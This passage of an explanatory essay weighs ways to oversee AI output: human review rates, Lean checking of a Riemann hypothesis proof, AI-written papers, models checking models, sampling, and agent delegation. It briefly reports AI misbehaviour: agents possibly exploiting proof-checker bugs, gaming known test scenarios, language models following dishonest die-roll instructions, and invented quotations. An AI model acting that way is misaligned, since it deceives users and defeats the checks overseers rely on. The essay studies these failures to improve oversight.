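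If a reviewer who knows the source can do the check in one minute instead of ten, every threshold falls to a tenth of its former value. Reviewing the language model's output is then justified at a catch rate of 14%, even when preventing an error is worth only an hour of time.

### Tired and hurried reviewers

Some critics doubt that overworked editors add anything. The Reuters Institute interviewed 20 newsroom leaders and experts in 2026, and their answers gave these critics some support. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, described middle managers as "super packed" with daily work before anyone asks them to deal with AI as well. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who holds a similar post at Czech Television, said it was "very easy not to open the citation snippets". Scroll limits how much its staff review because of fatigue.

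Simon warns in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* that tired or rushed journalists may simply approve whatever the AI produces. He adds that requiring people to check everything conflicts with AI's main attraction, which is producing more with less human work. Neither he nor the people interviewed give a measured rate of errors caught, so their accounts are better evidence of the strain on reviewers than of its effect on errors.

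In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy from 52% to 39% among people with access to the chatbot. But those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72%) as without the limit (75%). Even under time pressure, they rejected more than a quarter of the wrong answers.

Suppose a tired editor glances at each item for one minute and catches 20% of the flawed ones. About 94 flawed items remain, slightly fewer than perfect sources would leave. This takes 42 minutes of review per flawed item found, compared with two hours for the careful review. Hurried review can therefore be an efficient use of time, at least for errors that are easy to see, such as CNET's savings example. It would probably miss the reversed bus figures. If we count only the errors it removes, hurried review seems better than none.

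### When review provides cover

Believing that review works can also change how people behave. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies in areas like criminal justice and child welfare. He concluded that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt faulty systems and blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

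One of Green's examples is a man in Detroit whom police arrested because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

A publisher could fall into the same trap. Suppose a site trusts its tired editor, who catches 20% of flawed items, and so feels able to publish 1,250 items instead of 1,000. The number of flawed items that reach readers is

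1,250 × 0.118 × 0.80 = 118

which is as many as before the site introduced review. If the site also drops its AI label because an editor has seen everything, readers lose a reason to be careful. The European Commission's guidelines rule out such superficial review, but an outsider can't easily tell it from the real thing.

Green's first conclusion is less convincing for news summaries than for the systems he studied. Many of those systems make predictions, such as whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years. A judge can't look up the answer, and agencies adopt the software because they expect it to predict better than people do. Green reasonably argues that checking such a prediction is harder than making one. An editor who has the bus audit can check a summary's figures against it, and Beck and colleagues' participants caught most errors of that kind.

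Like Green, Gaube and colleagues accept that overseers miss errors and can introduce new ones, and that bad arrangements give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose making the individual reviewer one layer among several and judging the whole arrangement by how much it reduces harm. Green doesn't want to remove people either, but he would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before using a system.

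A newsroom could gather such evidence fairly cheaply by planting an error in each of 50 drafts and recording how many its editors find. If they found 35, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The newsroom would need a reliable way to remove the 15 missed errors before publication.

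## Proofs, second models and samples as substitutes for reading the output

Human reviewers take hours and still miss errors, so a publisher has good reason to ask whether something else could check the output instead. The best example comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code, which a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish, but mathematicians certified it as correct the next day.

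### A proof that nobody had read

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. People used to write this kind of code by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

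Readers don't have to trust the author of a Lean proof, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules of logic. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the steps, and whether or not anyone can follow them. Alpöge guided Claude over months of work, but the kernel's check would be just as reliable if he had only typed in the hypothesis. In mathematics of this kind, a person who controls only the input can rely on the output without reading it, provided that the checker works and the person stated the right theorem.

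### What people still have to inspect

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained these provisos eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He listed four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean itself. Software can largely answer the last three, but somebody who knows the subject has to answer the first by reading.

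Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is to let a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, though the kernel would never accept a proof of it.

A slip like this does little harm because no proof can follow. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wrote the Riemann hypothesis so that it covered only numbers that both equal 1 and differ from 1. The statement would be true because no such numbers exist, and a very short proof would pass every check.

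The actual statement is short. It concerns the zeta function, written ζ, and the complex numbers s at which the function equals zero. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. In ordinary notation it is:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½

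A number theorist can check this statement one condition at a time. The zeta function is zero at the negative even numbers, so the statement would be false without that exception. The function is undefined at 1, but Lean assigns every function a value at every point, so the definition excludes 1. The symbol ζ needs the most care, because the statement is worthless unless Lean's zeta function is the one mathematicians mean.

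The definition of the function and the formal statement of the hypothesis were settled well before Claude's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to fit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described both in July 2025, sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement.

The axioms need inspecting too. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and an author can add new ones. Anyone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and for Alpöge's theorem the list has three entries, all standard and routinely used by mathematicians. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets an author pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets an author merge objects declared equivalent.

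### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's questions one by one. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the official statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Finally, several programs written in different programming languages checked the exported proof. The export can't run as a program, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with these checks.

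Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, recorded a separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It included a scan of all 175,187 files for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption, a full compile, the list of axioms, and a second pass of every file through Lean's kernel. An independently written kernel called nanoda then checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on. None of these checks found an error. They are also quick on a large enough computer. Sutherland's run of nanoda took 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three.

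Mathematicians use several proof checkers because any one of them may have a bug. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, including some in Lean's own kernel. Some people then worried that an AI agent asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone had told it to, but he still built con-leche, a proof checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

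Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, the company behind the proof. That would be a real weakness if theirs were the only checks, but many others repeated parts of the work. The agent also mostly started programs that other people had written, and both mathematicians published their logs.

The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Two days after the announcement, a guide Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems had reached 265 pages and still reduced the central inequality to thirteen unproved hypotheses. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, less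 than half a percent of the original length, and it passed the same kinds of check. Mathematicians will therefore be reading the proof to learn from it rather than to find out whether it is correct.

### Checked code for a smaller theorem

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to a Quanta Magazine article that Torres summarises, most of the results came from a single prompt. This makes them a purer case of input control than Alpöge's months of work.

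Buzzard reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4, a different result that Buzzard calls impressive. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who sees a paper with Lean code attached could easily assume that a computer has checked the main result. Only a person who compares the theorem in the code with the one in the paper will learn that it hasn't.

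A sign error led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that had no Lean code. A proof checker catches this kind of mistake.

Sometimes even the statement is too long to check comfortably. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. A reader would need about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions to understand the formal statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a random mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is a good argument against most accidental errors, but not against a definition that is slightly too broad and so makes the theorem easier to prove.

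An outsider may also lack the computing power to run the checks. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until he could compile it, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A news site could partly do the same for the bus summary. A programmer could write a rule that the figure for last winter must equal a particular cell of the audit's table, and that the verb must be "fell" if the later figure is lower. This rule would block the reversed summary every time. But someone has to choose the right cell, which is the same problem as with the formal statement, and the rule doesn't check anything else in the text. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair and accurate summary, so no program can certify one as the kernel certifies a proof.

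### Sakana's AI Scientist

Most research is more like the bus summary than like a theorem. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities that produces whole papers on machine learning. The user names a field, and the system proposes ideas within it and discards any that closely resemble published work. It then writes and runs the code for its experiments, draws the charts and writes the paper.

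*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that develops many versions of an experiment in parallel and checks them automatically. The system labels a version "buggy" if the code crashes or if a model that can interpret images finds a chart misleading. Another model picks the most promising version to develop further. A program can easily detect a crash, but it can't easily detect code that runs smoothly and tests the wrong idea.

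The team submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One manuscript scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold for the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. The team then withdrew it, as planned.

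Before generation, people chose the workshop and gave the system its broad theme, which was the limitations of deep learning and ideas that had failed to overcome them. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* explains that they picked this workshop for its broad scope. They made further choices after generation had begun. They filtered the most promising outputs by hand at every stage, and selected three finished manuscripts by asking:

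- whether the idea suited the workshop
- whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors
- whether the formatting was correct

Nobody changed the text or the code. According to The Decoder, people "only provided the topic and selected the most promising papers for submission". That selection takes a lot of work, because to judge whether code implements an idea correctly, a person has to understand the idea and examine the code, which is a form of output review. According to an article in The Point, the paper published after peer review made weaker claims about automating the entire research process and noted that people had helped to filter the outputs.

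Lu and colleagues reply that the filtering did not improve the papers. They say that without it, the system would have produced the same three manuscripts among a larger number, at a higher cost. This is a fair point about what the system can write, but an unselected paper may still be much worse than the three the reviewers saw. Suppose, as an invented example, that one manuscript in 20 is good enough for a workshop. A team that submits the first three it gets has a 14% chance of including at least one good one (1 − 0.95³). A team that generates 60 will have three good ones on average and, if it judges well, can submit only those. The workshop result is therefore evidence about the system and its selectors together.

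The workshop's reviewers also missed problems. They complained mainly that the paper did not justify its method well enough. Yamada and colleagues, who had the code, also found that the paper did not make clear which part of the network it modified, that some figure captions were inaccurate, and that its datasets might overlap. If test questions also appear in the training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers. The team judged one of the three papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

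Lu and colleagues list other common failures, including inaccurate citations and code that doesn't implement the main idea. The citation errors occur even though the system searches a scholarly database over 20 rounds and writes a justification for every reference it adds. A database search can confirm that a paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it. The experiment used models from early 2025 or before, and paper quality rose with each generation of models, so newer systems may well make fewer of these mistakes.

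### A reviewer that accepts too much

In the last stage of the AI Scientist, a second model called the Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions on papers from 2025 with those of the conference, and its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier experiment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of weak papers that it rejects.

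Averages like this can hide large differences. The human reviewers wrongly accepted 17% of weak papers and wrongly rejected 52% of good ones, while the Automated Reviewer wrongly accepted 52% of weak papers and wrongly rejected 17% of good ones. The table applies these rates to an invented batch of 100 papers, of which 30 are good.

| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers accepted (of 30) | 14 | 25 |
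| Weak papers accepted (of 70) | 12 | 36 |
| Weak papers as a share of those accepted | 45% | 59% |

The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from a different conference and "good" means only that a conference accepted the paper. Even so, the Automated Reviewer looks useful as a first filter for papers that people will read afterwards, since it rejects few good ones. It would be a poor last check before publication, because it would let through three times as many weak papers as the human reviewers.

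### One model checking another at VG

At Norway's largest newspaper, VG, a second model works as a first filter. One model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day, and the second model checks the suggestions. In October 2026 it rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system, according to Trattner. A journalist then checks the suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

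A rejection rate of one in six may sound reassuringly strict. But it combines the faults that the second model caught with its false alarms, and it leaves out the faults it missed. Let p be the share of attempts with a fault, c the share of those faults that the second model catches, and f the share of sound attempts that it wrongly rejects. The rejection rate is

r = pc + (1 − p)f

VG's newsrooms know r but not p, c or f, and very different values of those three satisfy the equation. In each invented case below, the second model rejects 200 of 1,200 attempts and passes 1,000.

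| Invented case | Faulty attempts rejected | Sound attempts rejected | Faulty attempts passed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp checker | 180 | 20 | 10 | 95% |
| Weak checker, careless writer | 180 | 20 | 200 | 47% |
| Jumpy checker, careful writer | 40 | 160 | 20 | 67% |

If nobody read the 1,000 suggestions that passed, the newsroom's statistics would look the same in both cases, even though 1% of the published suggestions would be faulty in the first and 20% in the second.

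VG's journalists are well placed to find out which case they are in. Suppose that a journalist and the second model check the same 500 suggestions without seeing each other's verdicts. The journalist finds 30 faults, and the model finds 40, including 24 of the journalist's 30, or 80%. If the model catches 80% of all faults, there are about 50 in total (40 / 0.8). Together they found 46, so both missed about four. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them appear in a second catch.

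This estimate depends on the two checkers being independent. If both notice the same obvious faults and overlook the same subtle ones, their lists will overlap more, and the newsroom will think it has found nearly everything.

### Errors that two models share

Two language models are less likely to be independent than a model and a journalist. Developers train most models on much the same public text, and sometimes train one model on the output of another. If the model writing the bus summary reversed the figures because of a bias towards bad news, a second model with the same bias may well accept the sentence. The problem is probably worse if a newsroom uses the same model to write and check summaries.

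The effect on the number of missed errors can be large. If two checkers each miss a share m of the errors, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one checker's misses tell us nothing about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same errors. Take the 100 items in the earlier batch to which the system had added an error, and suppose that each checker misses 30% of them. With independent checkers, 9 errors survive. With a correlation of 0.5, about 20 survive, and with a correlation of 1 the second checker is useless and all 30 do. A publisher who assumes independence may therefore expect 9 errors when there are actually 20 or 30. At the Washington Post, a second model's check did not keep invented quotations out of the podcasts.

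Proof checkers can also share weaknesses. According to Sutherland's log, the versions of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, supplied with Lean could not handle one type of definition in the Riemann proof. Both stopped without giving a verdict, and a newer version of con-leche later accepted the proof. A language model, by contrast, often gives a confident verdict on something it can't check, much as Berlingske's tool produced a summary of an article it had never received.

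A newsroom can reduce the overlap by using a different kind of check for the second one. Ordinary software can search the source for the exact words of every quotation and block the item if one is missing. This would catch most invented quotations, however plausible they sound, but it would also block translated ones and pass real words attributed to the wrong speaker. For other claims, the second model could have to copy out the sentence of the audit that supports each one, and a program could confirm that the sentence appears there. The model might still pick an irrelevant sentence, but a person could compare it with the claim in a few seconds instead of searching through 60 pages.

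A second model's review is most convincing when it reports a problem, because an expert can then read the line in question and decide whether the objection is right. A report of no problems doesn't identify any particular line to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a human author. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

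### How many items to sample

Another substitute is to read only some of the items. If a share p of a pipeline's items are faulty, and an editor reads n of them at random, each one is sound with probability 1 − p. All n are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the editor sees at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To make this at least 95%, (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

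n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If one item in a hundred is faulty, this is 298.1, so the editor has to read 299 items. The table gives the result for other rates, assuming each item takes ten minutes to read.

| Share of items with a fault | Items to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% (the earlier language model pipeline) | 24 | 4 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

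When the error rate p is low, an editor must read about 3/p items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, so confirming that a pipeline is good takes much more reading than exposing a bad one. The formula assumes a steady stream of items, and a fixed batch requires somewhat less reading. If four of the Associated Press's 3,500 quarterly earnings stories were wrong, an editor would have to read about 1,850, a little over half, for the same chance.

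A clean sample is also easy to overrate. An editor who reads 299 items and finds no faults can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1%. But at a rate of 0.9%, a site that publishes 100 items a day would still publish more than six faulty ones a week.

All these figures assume that the editor recognises every fault. If the editor catches only a share c of the faults, c × p replaces p in the formula. At a catch rate of 31%, as for the specialist errors in the emissions experiment, and with one item in a hundred faulty, the editor would need to read 965 items instead of 299.

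### The items outside the sample

Sampling can provide oversight of the pipeline, but it offers very little protection against faults in any particular item. If an editor reads one summary in fifty, a faulty summary has a 98% chance of going out unread. Correcting every fault in the sample before publication would remove only about two of the 118 flawed items in the earlier batch of 1,000.

When an editor reads only a sample of the output, the number of faulty items published before the editor is likely to see one depends on the share of items read and barely on how common the fault is. An editor who reads one item in fifty needs 299 readings, and so 14,950 published items, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of them. By then about 150 faulty items have gone out. If the fault affects 0.1% of items, the editor needs about ten times as many published items, but again about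 150 of them are faulty. For a 95% chance, the number of faulty items is roughly 3 divided by the share the editor reads, so a publisher who would accept no more than 30 must have one item in ten read.

An editor can find faults sooner by concentrating on hard documents. In the earlier example, the system added errors to 16% of hard documents and 4% of easy ones. The editor would need to read 18 summaries of hard documents for a 95% chance of seeing such an error, compared with 74 of easy ones. The fault rate among hard documents would overstate the rate for the whole site, so it makes sense to read some of each and keep separate counts.

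Random samples are worst at revealing faults that occur only in unusual circumstances. Suppose one company in a thousand splits its shares in a given quarter, and the template gets all of those stories wrong. An editor who reads 299 randomly chosen earnings stories has a 26% chance of seeing at least one of them. Someone who thinks of share splits in advance can run the template on invented figures for a split and check the result in a minute.

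## Setting a task for an AI agent and judging only the result

An editor can test a template on an invented share split because she knows what the template should do with it. People who use AI agents often know much less in advance, because they set a goal and let the agent work out how to reach it. Suppose the owner of the bus site stops picking audits and instead types "make a page showing whether the city's buses are getting more punctual". An hour later the page is ready.

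### What a person hands over with a goal

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating a task also passes on authority and assigns responsibility for the outcome. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes delegation as permission for an agent to do a particular thing for a set period, which the human who granted it can revoke early. It distinguishes this from ownership, which ties the agent to the person responsible for it.

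Someone who picks a document for an ordinary pipeline delegates little authority, because programmers have already fixed the steps. But the agent building the bus page has to decide where to look for data, whether "late" means five minutes or ten, which winters to compare, and when it has done enough.

The entropy formula for pipelines extends to this case. Let G be the goal, Z the agent's steps (including the sources it uses) and Y the finished page. Then

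H(Z, Y | G) = H(Z | G) + H(Y | Z, G)

The first term on the right is the variation in the steps the agent might take towards the goal, and the second is the variation left in the page once those steps are known. If the agent makes 20 choices, each between two equally likely options, the first term is 20 bits, or about a million possible routes. Giving the agent the audit removes many of those choices. A goal therefore determines less of the page than a source does, even if both take equally long to type.

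More steps also mean more chances to go wrong. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of an error, and the errors are independent, only 61% of runs have no errors (0.99⁵⁰). A good agent corrects many of its own mistakes, so the share of runs that end with no errors left in the result may be much higher.

The finished page may not show how the agent got its figure. In one run, it copies last winter's figure from the audit. In another, it can't open the audit and takes a figure from an old press release. Both runs produce a tidy chart with two bars.

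### Writing a task that somebody can check

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between atomic execution, where an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, and open-ended delegation, where it may break an objective into sub-goals and pursue them. How much freedom an agent should have depends partly on how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. The owner of the bus site might let an agent draft the page freely but require his permission to publish, since he can delete a false story from a draft but can't make readers forget it once it's published.

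Their main proposal for specifying work is "contract-first decomposition". A person or agent should delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, they should divide the task further until each piece matches an available check, such as a test or a formal proof. The bus page might divide like this:

| Part of the task | Possible check |
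|---|---|
| Find the share of late buses each winter | A program confirms that each figure appears on the cited page |
| State whether punctuality improved | A program compares the two figures |
| Draw the chart | A program compares the bars with the figures |
| Decide whether the two winters are comparable | A person who knows how the city counts late buses |
| Decide what readers most need to know | An editor's judgement |

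The division would expose a reversed comparison with very little effort. But if the city changed its definition of "late" between the winters, the page would pass every automatic check in the table and still mislead readers. Tomašev and colleagues expect delegators to assign some pieces to people, and the last two rows need a person. Somebody also has to think to ask whether the two winters' figures are comparable, and a person who only typed the goal may not.

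Tomašev and colleagues recommend agreeing on monitoring before work starts, including how often the agent reports progress. Outcome-level monitoring checks the final result, while process-level monitoring follows the intermediate steps. Process-level monitoring takes more resources, but they consider it essential when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the result. It can include reading the model's written reasoning, though they warn that this doesn't always match what is going on inside the model.

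The delegator can verify a finished task by inspecting it directly or by asking a trusted third party to do so. Cryptography can prove that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input. Several agents can also judge the result, with a reward for those who side with the majority.

At Berlingske, the source article never reached the AI tool. Cryptographic proof would have helped there, because it would not have matched the intended input. It wouldn't help with the reversed bus figures, since a language model can run exactly as designed and still write a false sentence. A majority vote among several models could catch the reversal, unless most of them share the same weakness.

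Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be found long after a task is marked complete. They suggest treating the work as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period. This suits a customer who examines the result, but a publisher who reads none of the output will never challenge it, so all of it will be treated as successful.

The paper also warns against asking people to check too much. Overseers who receive constant requests may start approving them by habit, so a system should let routine steps through and require a justification when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. People who delegate all their routine work may also lose the skill to judge it. The paper suggests giving them some tasks that an agent could have done, although this is inefficient in the short term. These proposals are plausible, but the paper supports them with arguments and earlier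 research, not with a trial of the whole framework.

### Rules, examples and goals in a die-roll experiment

The form of an instruction can also change what people ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a task in which participants see a die roll, report the number and earn more for higher numbers. Participants can therefore earn more by lying. Honest reports average 3.5, so a participant who always reports six earns about 71% more than an honest one.

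Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had software do it, and instructed the software in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2" | About 75% |
| By choosing example data for the software to learn from | About half |
| By setting a broad goal, from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

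A participant who cheats with explicit rules has to enter a false number, while one who sets a broad goal only has to favour profit. That difference probably explains much of the fall in honesty. The effects also appeared when participants had no choice about delegating, so they can't simply come from dishonest people choosing to use a machine.

Köbis and colleagues then let people write instructions in ordinary language. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, and added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". People didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to, but the machines complied more often. Roughly 25% to 40% of human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions, depending on the task, compared with about 60% to 95% for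 language models. A prohibition written for the specific task made the models follow dishonest instructions less often, but usually didn't stop them altogether.

The experiment is good evidence that the form of an input matters even when the task and the payment stay the same. A vague goal can convey a wish its author would be embarrassed to spell out. A publisher who tells an agent to "get as many readers as possible" is in a similar position to the participants who chose profit.

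The percentages are weak evidence about everyday work, though, because the researchers built the task around a temptation to lie, the sums were small, and the true answer was always visible. The owner of the bus site gains nothing from reversed percentages. An honest person with a vague goal may still get a false page by innocent mistake, but this experiment measured only dishonest requests. The agents were also models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

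### Do experienced users still watch their agents?

Usage data from real work can show how closely people follow an agent's steps. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval.

Blockchain News reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between messages from the user.

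The favourable reading is that experienced users no longer approve each small step but still watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. New users have less need to interrupt because the agent keeps stopping to ask for permission. The sceptical reading is that many experienced users have stopped looking. The Decoder emphasised that experienced users gave the agent much more freedom without intervening much more often.

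The averages fit both readings. Suppose sessions with and without automatic approval have the same number of turns. Experienced users might interrupt 9% of turns in both kinds of session. Or they might never interrupt the 40% of sessions that run automatically and interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%, which also averages 9% (0.6 × 15). In the second case, nobody may have been watching the automatic sessions.

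Comparing interruptions per turn could also mislead if experienced users have longer turns. If a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 30, the interruption rates are 0.5 and 0.3 per 100 actions, so the experienced user interrupts less often for the same amount of work. The program asked for approval by default, so, according to the study, part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users who changed the setting to suit their preferences once they knew what the agent could do.

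Experienced users as a group probably haven't stopped paying attention, since anyone who interrupts the agent must have noticed something. But neither the automatic approval rate nor the interruption rate measures whether anyone examined the result. A programmer who lets the agent run for an hour and then reads every changed line counts as an automatic approver who never interrupts, and so does one who reads nothing. Recording how often people open the changed files would distinguish the two much better.

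Requiring approval for every action doesn't guarantee attention either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the requests. This figure alone doesn't show how carefully they review them. If 97% of the actions are harmless, a perfectly careful person would approve 97%, but a careless person could approve the same share while refusing the wrong actions.

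In auto mode, software screens the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic found that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and made it the default on several plans. Users at business customers that adopted it also submitted about 25% more code changes, though these customers may have differed from others to begin with. This is decent evidence against requiring constant manual approval. But screening actions, such as blocking a command to delete the wrong folder, doesn't establish that the finished program does what the user wanted. And because automatic approval is now the default on those plans, how often it is used will be even weaker evidence of how much people trust the agent.

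### Software that nobody reads

Some programmers have stopped reading the result as well. In February 2026 StrongDM, a security software company, published rules forbidding people on one of its teams to write or review code. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that people supply specifications and scenarios, and agents write and test code until it meets them. Willison (2026), a software developer who had seen a demonstration, linked this to the "Dark Factory", a label for programming in which no human looks at the code.

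A scenario describes something that should happen when a person uses the product. In an invented example, a former employee tries to log in and the system refuses. According to *Software Factory paradigm*, the team stores its scenarios outside the code so that the agents can't tailor their work to them. It then measures "satisfaction", the share of observed runs that succeed, instead of recording a single pass or fail. The agents also built imitations of outside services such as Slack so they can test the product against them as often as needed.

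StrongDM's engineers do more than pick a topic, because they also decide in advance what would count as failure and learn something about the finished software from the scores. Without reading any code, they can stop a fault before it reaches a customer by holding back a version with a poor score. This is item-level oversight, but only of the faults that the scenarios cover.

Holding the scenarios back is sensible, because a program can pass a known test without solving the problem behind it. For example, an agent that knows the test uses an employee called Smith could write code that refuses everyone called Smith. But repeated attempts weaken this protection. Suppose a faulty version has a 5% chance of passing all the scenarios, and an agent submits 20 different faulty versions. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

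1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The team could reduce this risk by keeping a second set of scenarios and running it only once, at the end.

An average score is also less reassuring for security software than for most products. A 99% satisfaction rate may be excellent if the failures are rare accidents, but an attacker looks for a case that fails and then uses it every time. The imitation services pose a different problem. An agent that misunderstands how Slack works might build the same mistake into both the product and its copy of Slack. The tests would then pass, and the mistake would show up only when a customer connected the real service.

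Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) criticises the team for treating human code review as an obstacle rather than a safeguard, and argues that existing regulation isn't ready for this way of working. Human reviewers miss many faults, but they can catch some that tests don't. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, an agent's code contained hidden faults that had passed the supplied tests, and programmers found only 39% of them. StrongDM's scenarios are probably much more thorough than those basic tests, which would leave a reviewer less to find.

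Cost seems a weak reason to avoid review. McCarthy's benchmark is for a team to spend at least $1,000 a day on AI use per human engineer. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, that would pay for ten hours of review. The stronger reasons are speed and the amount of code, which may be more than people can read at any price.

### Code that passes its tests but that a maintainer would refuse

Programmers judge code by more than whether it works. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes, but a maintainer decides which changes to merge into the project. Maintainers often turn down working code because it is hard to follow, ignores the project's conventions or risks breaking something else.

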